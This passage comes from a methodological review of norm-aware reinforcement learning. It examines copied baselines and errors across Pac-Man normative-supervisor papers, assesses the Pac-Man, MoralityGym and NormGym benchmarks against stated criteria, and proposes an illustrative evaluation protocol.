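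Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had earlier compared their agents with those of Noothigattu and colleagues, and had a better basis for doing so because they used the same maze layout. The older method scored 1,268.5 points, and the supervised agents scored 1,216.67 and 1,209.86. They were right to call the results comparable, because the gap of 50 to 60 points amounts to five or six extra wins in 100 games, which could easily be due to chance.

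Repeatedly copying results from paper to paper also introduces errors. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes the same work by Noothigattu and colleagues, but says that the number of ghosts eaten fell from around two to one when the agent gave enough weight to the norm. It calls this similar to its own result of about 0.03 ghosts per game. One ghost per game and 0.03 can't both be the relevant figure for the same setting, so one of the two descriptions is mistaken or refers to a different condition. Anyone who wants to use the number has to get it from the original, and finding that takes some care because Adam and Eiter cite an earlier version under a different title, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018).

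### A new reasoner in an old framework

In that 2023 paper, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter replaced the theorem prover in the normative supervisor with an answer set solver. They built on the older Java framework, which already connected the reasoner to the game, then trained their agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. This is a good design for a comparison because it changes the reasoner but keeps the game and most of the surrounding software the same.

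However, they took the old reasoner's results from *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, rather than printing new ones. Under Vegetarian, which in both papers forbids eating the blue ghost, the copied baseline looks better on wins and score. The table compares it with the new reasoner and with a later result for the old one, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues published in 2022.

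| Vegetarian agent | Test games | Win rate | Average score | Blue ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reasoner, as copied | not stated | 94.01% | 1,413.80 | 0.01 |
| New reasoner | 1,000 | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 |
| Old reasoner, 2022 result | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 |

The copied row matches the 2022 paper's preliminary vegetarian test, which used 100 training games and 100 test games, so the baseline had less than half the new agent's training and a tenth of its test games. The row's win rate of 94.01% also seems to be a copying error, because the 2022 paper reports 94% and neither 100 nor 1,000 games can produce exactly 94.01%.

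The order reverses on every measure when the comparison uses the result from 1,000 games. The new reasoner then has more wins and a higher score, and the old one has fewer violations. The lower win rate of Hatschka and colleagues' agent disappears once both agents have the same amount of training and testing. They had suggested that it was probably due to Pac-Man's preference for losing a game over eating a ghost, which may still describe how their agent plays.

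Neither ordering is good evidence that one reasoner is better. With 1,000 games each, the difference in wins is about one standard error, and the difference in violations is a single ghost. Under Vegan, where the training and test games do match, the agent ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games with the new reasoner and 43 with the old one, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

The result on speed is more convincing. The new reasoner took 6.7 seconds per game and the old one took 10.1. Hatschka and colleagues name a single laptop for these times, which suggests that they ran the old supervisor themselves. If they did, the same games would also have given them win rates and ghost counts for a matched comparison.

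### When two published results agree

Published numbers can also hold up in another study. The normative supervisor amounts to Adam and Eiter's planner with one-step plans, so the planner's one-step results on the 20 × 11 board are an unplanned replication of the supervisor's.

| Agent on the 20 × 11 board | Win rate | Average score | Forbidden ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms, Neufeld and colleagues | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | not applicable |
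| No norms, Adam and Eiter | 92% | 1,559 | not applicable |
| Vegan, supervisor | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, one-step planner | 91% | 1,204 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian, supervisor | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 |
| Vegetarian, one-step planner | 90% | 1,343 | 0.00 |

The planner rows are for a window radius of 3. Each team wrote its own norm encodings, trained its own agents and protected a different ghost under Vegetarian, yet their results are very close. Both ghosts move at random, so the choice of ghost should make little difference. This agreement is good reason to trust a comparison between the supervisor's published figures and Adam and Eiter's results for longer plans on the same board.

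Before copying a rival's result, researchers can check for such agreement by comparing a condition that both papers share. A norm-blind agent is the obvious choice, because most experiments include one anyway. In the 2026 comparison, they would compare a norm-blind agent from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues with the norm-blind DQN agent of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler. If both won about as many games and ate about as many ghosts, the two games would probably be the same in the respects that matter. If the Lopez-Miguel agent ate only half as many ghosts, the copied violation counts would come from a much easier task.

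An anchor mainly tests whether the board, the game rules and the quality of the underlying agent match between papers. Two norm-blind agents may play alike even if the papers count violations differently or one rival method was tuned much more than the other.

### Choosing between rerunning, porting and citing

Researchers who need a result for a competing method have three options. They can rerun its original code in the new experiment. They can reimplement the competing method in their own software, or their own method in the competing method's software, as Hatschka and colleagues did. Or they can cite the published figure.

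A published figure shows what a method's inventors achieved with a method they understood. A competitor who reruns it may choose poor settings, misread the code or stop trying once the result looks bad enough. Citing the figure avoids this real risk, but it doesn't correct for a different board or base agent. The choice of published experiment would have helped or hurt policy fixes far more than any planner setting in Adam and Eiter's table.

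Researchers can catch careless mistakes in a rerun by first testing the rival method in its original set-up. For the policy fix, this means trying to reproduce the published result of about 20 ghosts eaten in 1,000 Vegan games on the 20 × 11 board. A count of 12 or 30 would be close enough, but 100 would point to a mistake or a very different base agent, and the researcher should find the cause before moving to a new board.

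The choice can follow these steps:

1. List the facts of the published experiment beside those of the new one: board, ghosts, norms, base agent and its inputs, training and tuning budgets, test games, and definition of a violation.
2. If the board, the ghosts or the content of the norms differ, do not use the published figure for a ranking. Rerun or port the method.
3. If they match, compare the norm-blind agents. If these disagree by more than chance allows, rerun or port.
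4. If the norm-blind agents agree, ask whether the remaining differences could plausibly close the gap between the methods. Cite the figure only if they could not.
5. When a new run is necessary, rerun the original code if it works. Otherwise port the method, and reproduce a published result before testing anything new.
6. If neither is feasible, report the published figure in the text, outside the ranked table.

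If a fact in the first step is unknown, it should count as a difference until someone checks it. Authors can often settle the question with one email, and in the 2026 comparison one author had worked on both papers.

If researchers move the new method into the rival's framework instead of rewriting the rival, the rival stays as its inventors built it, and the researchers adapt the method they know best. But the framework may not suit the new method. For instance, an NRB agent has to train for millions of steps, so a framework built for a few hundred games could be too slow.

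Each option supports a different claim. The examples below assume that the NRB agent had the lower violation count.

| What the researchers did | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Reran the rival's code on the same board, with matched budgets and tests | "The NRB agent broke the norm less often than the policy fix." |
| Wrote their own version and reproduced a published result with it | "The NRB agent broke the norm less often than our implementation of the policy fix." |
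| Cited a result from a matching set-up, with agreeing norm-blind agents | "The NRB agent broke the norm less often than the earlier paper reports for the policy fix on the same board." |
| Cited a result from a different or unknown set-up | "The earlier paper reports 0.19 violations per game for the policy fix, in an experiment that may differ from ours." |

Only the first supports an unqualified "outperforms", and only for the boards and norms tested. Copied rows should keep their original precision and be visibly marked, with their source and test conditions in a note below the table. Bolding the best figure in a column is misleading when the column mixes new and copied results, because it ranks numbers that may come from different games.

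Rerunning policy fixes on the 5 × 18 board looks feasible. Adam and Eiter have published their code, which already contains the vegan and vegetarian rules and very probably this board. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have published theirs along with trained models. The planner needs a ranking of the available actions, which a DQN agent's Q-values provide directly. Testing 20 norm-blind agents would take about 15 hours of planning per norm base. OFTEN-DEEPRL would take more work because its planner also has to run throughout training.

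## What a common benchmark should fix

A benchmark is a public set of tasks with agreed rules for training, testing and scoring. If researchers published results for every new method on the same benchmark, they would have less need to rerun rival methods or copy their results. Norm-aware reinforcement learning has no agreed benchmark yet. The three candidates are the Pac-Man tests and two suites from 2026, MoralityGym and NormGym.

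### The criteria

Most of the criteria below answer a problem that has already upset a comparison between norm-aware agents.

| Criterion | What the benchmark fixes | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned environment | Board, movement rules, scoring and available actions, under a version number | Two papers use one name for different games |
| Machine-readable norms | One formal definition of each norm | "Vegetarian" protects the blue ghost in one paper and the orange ghost in another |
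| One violation checker | A separate program that counts violations from the events of the game | Each method misses different violations |
| Tasks that provoke violations | A norm-blind agent must break the norm | An agent complies by luck or for lack of opportunity |
| Norms of graded difficulty | A range from single bans to conflicts | All methods score near the top, or all near the bottom |
| Declared prior knowledge | A list of the models, formulas and features each method received | A method that knows how the ghosts move passes for a fast learner |
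| Budget tiers | A few set amounts of training, computing time and tuning | Extra training passes for a better method |
| Held-out tests | Boards or norms that nobody used for tuning | Settings work on one board only |
| Reference agents at both ends | A norm-blind agent and a nearly perfect one | Nobody can tell whether 0.8 is a good score |

Machine-readable norms take the most work to provide, because the methods need them in different formal languages. A benchmark can publish one reference definition of each norm, together with recorded games with every violation marked. Anyone who translates a norm for a new method can then check that the translation flags the same moves.

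### Pac-Man

Pac-Man has the most published results and a good range of norms, from a single ban to a conflict with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Norm-blind agents also commit violations reliably on the 5 × 18 board. The averages that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report imply that their norm-blind agents broke each of the vegan and vegetarian rules in at least 90% of games.

Its main weakness is the small number of boards, because results from one board may not hold on another. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023), a thesis at TU Wien, tested agents that estimate future violations and future score separately. Such an agent first narrows its choice to the moves with the fewest expected violations, within a small tolerance, and then picks the one with the highest expected score. During training, the normative supervisor supplied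 a penalty after each move.

Schiehl trained these lexicographic agents on the vegan rule in a miniature maze with one ghost and 11 pellets, and then in the 20 × 11 maze. Each agent played 1,000 test games.

| Maze | Agent | Training games | Win rate | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 5 | Norm-blind DQN | 19,000 | 94.5% | 0.99 |
| 7 × 5 | Lexicographic DQN | 19,000 | 95.0% | 0.001 |
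| 20 × 11 | Norm-blind DQN | 9,000 | 17.1% | 1.08 |
| 20 × 11 | Lexicographic DQN | 9,000 | 3.0% | 1.19 |

The results for the miniature maze are averages over five agents, while those for the larger maze come from one agent each. The method appeared to almost solve the problem in the miniature maze, but in the larger one, the agent that was supposed to spare ghosts ate slightly more of them than the norm-blind agent. The shorter training does not explain this failure, because a lexicographic DQN trained for only 9,000 games in the miniature maze won 98.7% of its games and ate no ghosts.

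The agent's handling of norms was probably not the main cause either, since the norm-blind DQN failed too. It won 68.2% of games after 54,000 training games, and further training helped little. On the same board, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had won about 91% of games with a much simpler agent that used hand-chosen features and trained on 250 games. The more likely cause is therefore Schiehl's network or its settings. Schiehl concludes that both need tuning in every new environment, which was hard here because training and testing one lexicographic agent in the larger maze took over 24 hours. A benchmark with a single small board would not have revealed this problem.

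The benchmark should also put a version number on smaller details, such as whether agents can stand still. Schiehl's table-based agents could, but the neural-network agents had to move at every step. Another test in the thesis shows that standing still is sometimes the only compliant move. In a 7 × 3 maze without food, Pac-Man starts between two power pellets with a ghost beyond each. If he moves either way, he eats a pellet and then a ghost, whereas staying put loses the game without breaking a norm. The table-based lexicographic agent stayed put in every test game. When Schiehl removed that option, it always ate the orange ghost, which the norm base ranked as the lesser violation.

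Puzzles like this would be a useful addition to any benchmark because the right answer is known, training is quick, and a wrong answer shows which kind of norm a method mishandles.

The thesis also shows why the checker should be separate from the methods. It traces one eaten ghost in an earlier experiment to the supervisor's failure to account for ghosts that reach a power pellet at the same moment as Pac-Man. An agent trained on the supervisor's penalties gets no penalty for eating such a ghost. If the supervisor also did the scoring, the violation would be missing from the results too.

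### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent has to reach a goal square while a trolley runs towards people, animals or robots. Depending on the problem, the agent can pull a lever to divert the trolley, push a bystander into its path, or sacrifice itself.

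In one of these worlds, PushOrSwitch, five people die if the agent does nothing. Diverting the trolley kills three, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. The best choice depends on whether avoiding deaths matters more than avoiding personal violence. Each problem therefore comes with a "morality chain", a strict ranking of its norms.

Every norm i receives a score Mᵢ between 0 and 1. For a prohibition, Mᵢ is 1 minus the average degree to which the agent does the forbidden thing. The morality metric combines the scores as

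M = Σ wᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has the weight

w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. At β = 0.01, a two-norm chain has weights of 200 and 1. This gives the following results in PushOrSwitch:

| Choice | Deaths | Score for avoiding deaths | Score for not pushing | Metric if not pushing ranks first | Metric if avoiding deaths ranks first |
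|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The metric puts the choices in the right order under both rankings, but its size is misleading. When the norm against pushing ranks first, saving two lives by pulling the lever raises the metric by only 0.002, while pushing someone in one episode out of a hundred would lower it by about five times as much. In a chain of six norms, the top weight is about 21 billion times the bottom one, so the lower norms have no visible effect once the metric is rounded. These weights come close to the strict ranking that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler avoided with a small b. Rosen and colleagues also plot the score for each norm separately, and those plots are more informative than the total.

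The software passes norm events to one shared checker, which satisfies two of the criteria. It can also turn violations into a cost signal for training. Breaking a ban on an act such as pushing counts once per episode, however often the agent repeats the act, while harm counts in proportion to the number of victims.

#### The baselines

Rosen and colleagues tested four learning agents and one that acts at random:

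- Plain, norm-blind PPO.
- "PPO Shaped", which subtracts 50 times the moral cost from the reward.
- PPO-Lagrangian, whose penalty adjusts itself to keep the cost below a limit.
- CPO, which restricts each update so that the expected cost stays below a limit.

Each agent trained for 1 million steps, or 500,000 in the two simplest scenarios. The settings were mostly library defaults, and the results are averages over three random seeds. By default, the software estimates each score from 100 test episodes.

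PPO Shaped had the highest metric values in all 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain, from 0.786 to 0.996. CPO came second in 12 of them. The random agent beat plain PPO in 12 combinations, PPO-Lagrangian in 13 and CPO in two. In one of those two, where the agent can push, switch or sacrifice itself, the random agent scored 0.955 and CPO scored 0.849.

A random agent can do this well because the metric doesn't measure whether the agent reaches its goal. The software also calculates the average task reward, but the main results table leaves it out. Without it, readers can't tell a careful agent from one that wanders and rarely pushes anybody.

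The constrained algorithms' poor results are weak evidence against them. Rosen and colleagues set the cost limit at 0, but in PushOrSwitch every choice kills somebody, so no policy can meet that limit. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty therefore keeps rising throughout training. Rosen and colleagues list a step size of 15 for these increases, and according to OmniSafe's documentation, results are sensitive to this setting. PPO Shaped learned from a cost that used the same weights as the metric it was later scored on. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian received that cost too, but with a limit that is impossible to meet in some problems.

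MoralityGym also shows why a benchmark needs version numbers. The conference paper by Rosen and colleagues gives a penalty of 1 point per step, while an appendix to the extended version gives 0.1. Over 50 steps the difference is 45 points, nearly half the 100-point reward for reaching the goal. The values are configurable, so a paper that uses MoralityGym should state the release and reward settings.

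The suite has no optimal agent to compare others against. The best agent tested scored 0.786 in Switch7, one of the harder scenarios, but readers can't tell whether an optimal agent would score 0.8 or 1. In worlds this small, an exhaustive search could probably find the optimal policy and its score.

### NormGym

NormGym tests whether a newcomer can discover a norm. In Pac-Man and MoralityGym, the designer writes the norms down in advance, and an NRB or a planner receives them in full. An agent can be good at obeying rules but bad at discovering them, so NormGym results can't be used to rank methods designed for stated norms.

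Its design still meets more of the criteria than the other two. The 50 norms each have a formal condition and fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example | What the agent has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | Its own position |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on three turns in a row | The clock or its own past moves |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | Other agents' positions |
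| Allocation | 11 | Each group has its own exit | Group membership or who has which seat |

In the first phase, the newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with simulated customers. At least one customer ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe sanctions. A language-model agent writes down what it believes the norm to be and revises this during the phase. In the second phase, the belief is fixed, and the agent plays three test episodes in the café and three in one of nine other layouts, such as a library or a bank. With 50 norms, that makes 300 test episodes.

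Li and colleagues built every test so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm. If the rule forbids the bottom door, for example, the agent's seat is next to that door. An agent therefore can't comply merely because it had no incentive to break the norm. It can still comply by staying put, as the penalised DQN agents often did, so the main measure is joint success.

The reference agents make the results easy to interpret:

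| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success in other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the norm | 0% | 0% |
| DQN, better of two networks | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, norm hidden | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, norm hidden | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, norm given | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Planner with the norm (oracle) | 100% | 100% |

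The oracle shows that every test has a compliant solution. The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, separate discovering the norm from obeying it. Telling the model the norm raised its joint success in the café by about 47 points. It still fell 9 points short of the oracle because it sometimes failed to follow the stated norm or finish the task.

The human baseline needs more care. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The table gives the best result for each norm. This is enough to show that people can solve most of the tasks, as intended, but it overstates how well a typical person would do.

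With a million training steps per norm, the DQN agents succeeded on some access and allocation norms but on no procedure or coordination norms. This may be partly because their input included their last move but no earlier ones, so they couldn't tell whether a third move in a row would break the rule in the table. An NRB's automaton tracks this kind of history. A separate benchmark track in which agents receive the norm would therefore suit NRBs and planners, and the formal conditions for it already exist.

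NormGym also has held-out norms for testing methods that train on the benchmark. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. One version learned to judge whether another agent's move broke a norm. Its accuracy on held-out norms rose from 53% to 80%, but its joint success in the full café test stayed at zero, so a benchmark that tested only judging would have shown a large improvement. The best version, trained on both judging and acting, reached 13.7% joint success in the full test, or 7 of 51 episodes.

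### How the three candidates compare

| Criterion | Pac-Man | MoralityGym | NormGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned environment | Several boards share the name | Public code, but two values for the step penalty | Fixed layouts, rewards and seed scheme |
| Machine-readable norms | A separate encoding for each method | Yes | Yes |
| One violation checker | No | Yes, but repeated acts count once | Yes |
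| Tasks that provoke violations | Nearly always on the 5 × 18 board | Varies by problem | Always |
| Graded difficulty | Six norm bases | One to seven relevant norms per problem | Four families |
| Declared prior knowledge | Described in prose, if at all | Observations and cost signal described | Lists what agents can and can't see |
| Budget tiers | None | One budget per scenario | One budget per type of agent |
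| Held-out tests | None | None in the published results | Nine layouts and 17 norms |
| References at both ends | Norm-blind agent only | Random and norm-blind agents only | Both |

Pac-Man is the most practical starting point for a benchmark of agents that receive explicit norms, because four kinds of method already run on it. Its gaps are mostly organisational, and NormGym shows how to fill them.

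### An illustrative protocol for Pac-Man

The protocol below is an example based on the criteria, and no laboratory has adopted it. It covers Vegan and Vegetarian, the two norm bases that all four kinds of method can handle.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main board | The 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, all five actions available, and one numbered release of the code |
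| Norms | Vegan: eat no ghost. Vegetarian: eat no orange ghost. 100 recorded games for testing translations |
| Checker | A separate program that counts every ghost eaten, including those caught on a power pellet |
| Inputs | The same 83 features for every agent, with any further model or formula declared |
| Short tier | 2.5 million environment steps |
| Long tier | 20 million environment steps |
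| Timed tier | 5 core-hours on a named processor, with any number of steps |
| Starting agents | Supervisors and policy fixes all correct the same 20 norm-blind agents in each tier, whose training counts towards the budget |
| Tuning | One entry with settings fixed in advance, and one after 20 trials of five agents each |
| Choosing settings | Highest joint success over 1,000 games per agent, with the average score as tie-breaker |
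| Final test | 20 new agents per entry, with 1,000 new games each |
| Second board | The 20 × 11 maze, with 20 agents trained from scratch using the long-tier settings and no further tuning |
| References | An agent that never moves, 20 norm-blind agents per tier, and a slow planner with an exact model of the ghosts |

Training budgets measured in steps favour different methods from budgets measured in hours, so the protocol has tiers for both. Testing twenty agents on 1,000 games each is enough to detect moderate differences between methods, and planners can still finish in a reasonable time.

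The second board, included because of Schiehl's result, tests whether settings chosen on one board still work on another. The norm-blind agents also train on it, so that readers can tell whether a failure comes from the handling of norms or from the underlying learner.

The slow planner could take up to ten seconds per move. At around 100 moves per game, 100 games would take at most 28 hours. The planner would show what score and compliance are possible on this board when time hardly matters, although it would not be a true oracle.

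At the published rate of 5 core-hours per 20 million steps, a full NRB entry takes about 2,000 core-hours, including the norm-blind agents, and more than half of that is tuning. A server with 64 equally fast cores would finish in about 31 hours. The long and timed tiers are the same for an NRB, so one set of runs covers both. A policy fix needs no training beyond that of the shared agents, but testing it at 54 milliseconds per move would take about 30 hours for each norm base and tier. OFTEN-DEEPRL may be too slow for the long tier, in which case its row there stays empty and it is compared only in the other two tiers.

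The organisers should also fix the ranking rule before anyone submits results. One method ranks above another in a tier only if the 95% interval for the difference in joint success excludes zero. Otherwise they tie. Each combination of tier and norm base has its own ranking, and there is no overall winner.

Published figures can already fill part of one results table. The PPO agents of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained for 20 million steps both with the vegetarian rule and without it, which matches the long tier:

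| Agent (Vegetarian, long tier) | Win rate | Orange ghosts per game | Joint success | Score as share of 1,395 | Blue ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0% | 0 | 0% | Below 0% | 0 |
| Norm-blind PPO | 85.2% | 1.82 | 0–9.2% | 107% | 1.82 |
| NRB with PPO | 87.7% | 0.024 | 85.3–87.7% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Policy fix on norm-blind PPO | to run | to run | to run | to run | to run |
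| OFTEN-DEEPRL | to run | to run | to run | to run | to run |
| Slow planner | to run | to run | to run | to run | to run |

A proper entry would report direct counts of joint success instead of ranges and use a penalty weight tuned for PPO. A complete table would also give an interval for each figure, the results of the best and worst of the 20 agents, the number of times the norm applied, and the typical and slowest times per move.

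### The case against a single benchmark

Once everyone reports results on one board, researchers will overfit to it by keeping the ideas that happen to work there. This can happen even if every paper stays within its tuning allowance, because the field as a whole will have run thousands of trials on the same maze. Success on one board can be a poor predictor of success on another, as Schiehl's agents show.

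A second, held-out board stops helping once people design for it too, so it is better to replace it with every release and have someone who is not competing choose the new one. The organisers would rerun the reference agents each time to link the old results to the new ones. Controls for shortcuts also help. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the simulated customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six, but the other two showed a weakness that the ordinary test had missed.

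A rule against eating ghosts in Pac-Man has little in common with traffic law or medical ethics. The game also reports exactly when Pac-Man eats a ghost, whereas a car would have to detect violations from camera images. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that detection errors could lead to missing or undeserved penalties. NormGym's sanctions are public, immediate and always correct, unlike most real disapproval.

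Toy norms are useful for finding failures. The usual defense of them is that they isolate the logical structure, and an agent that can't handle an exception for blue ghosts is unlikely to handle the exceptions in a highway code. Passing a toy benchmark is much weaker evidence that a method is ready for a road or a hospital. A benchmark could provide stronger evidence by adding a version in which the signal for a violation is sometimes wrong.

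Every environment favours some methods over others. Pac-Man takes little compute per step, which helps methods that learn by trial and error. Its ghosts follow rules simple enough to fit in a short logic program, which helps planners. Norm bases with deadlines favour NRBs, because the planners can't express deadlines. NormGym describes the scene in words, which helps language models.

Tiers and declared prior knowledge reveal this bias but don't remove it. The benchmark could balance it by including a task that suits each family: a norm that changes halfway through for policy fixes, a conflict with a deadline for NRBs, and a hidden norm for agents that learn from others. Separate results for each task would show where a method is useful, while an average would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

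A benchmark can also favor its designers' own methods. The Vienna groups know Pac-Man and its code better than any newcomer, so they are well placed to build the benchmark, but outsiders should choose the held-out boards and run the final tests.

These objections count more against requiring a single game than against sharing rules. A laboratory that prefers a driving simulator could still adopt the separate checker, the tiers, the tuning allowance and the reference agents. Its scores would not be comparable with Pac-Man scores, but readers could judge the agent comparisons in both environments the same way.
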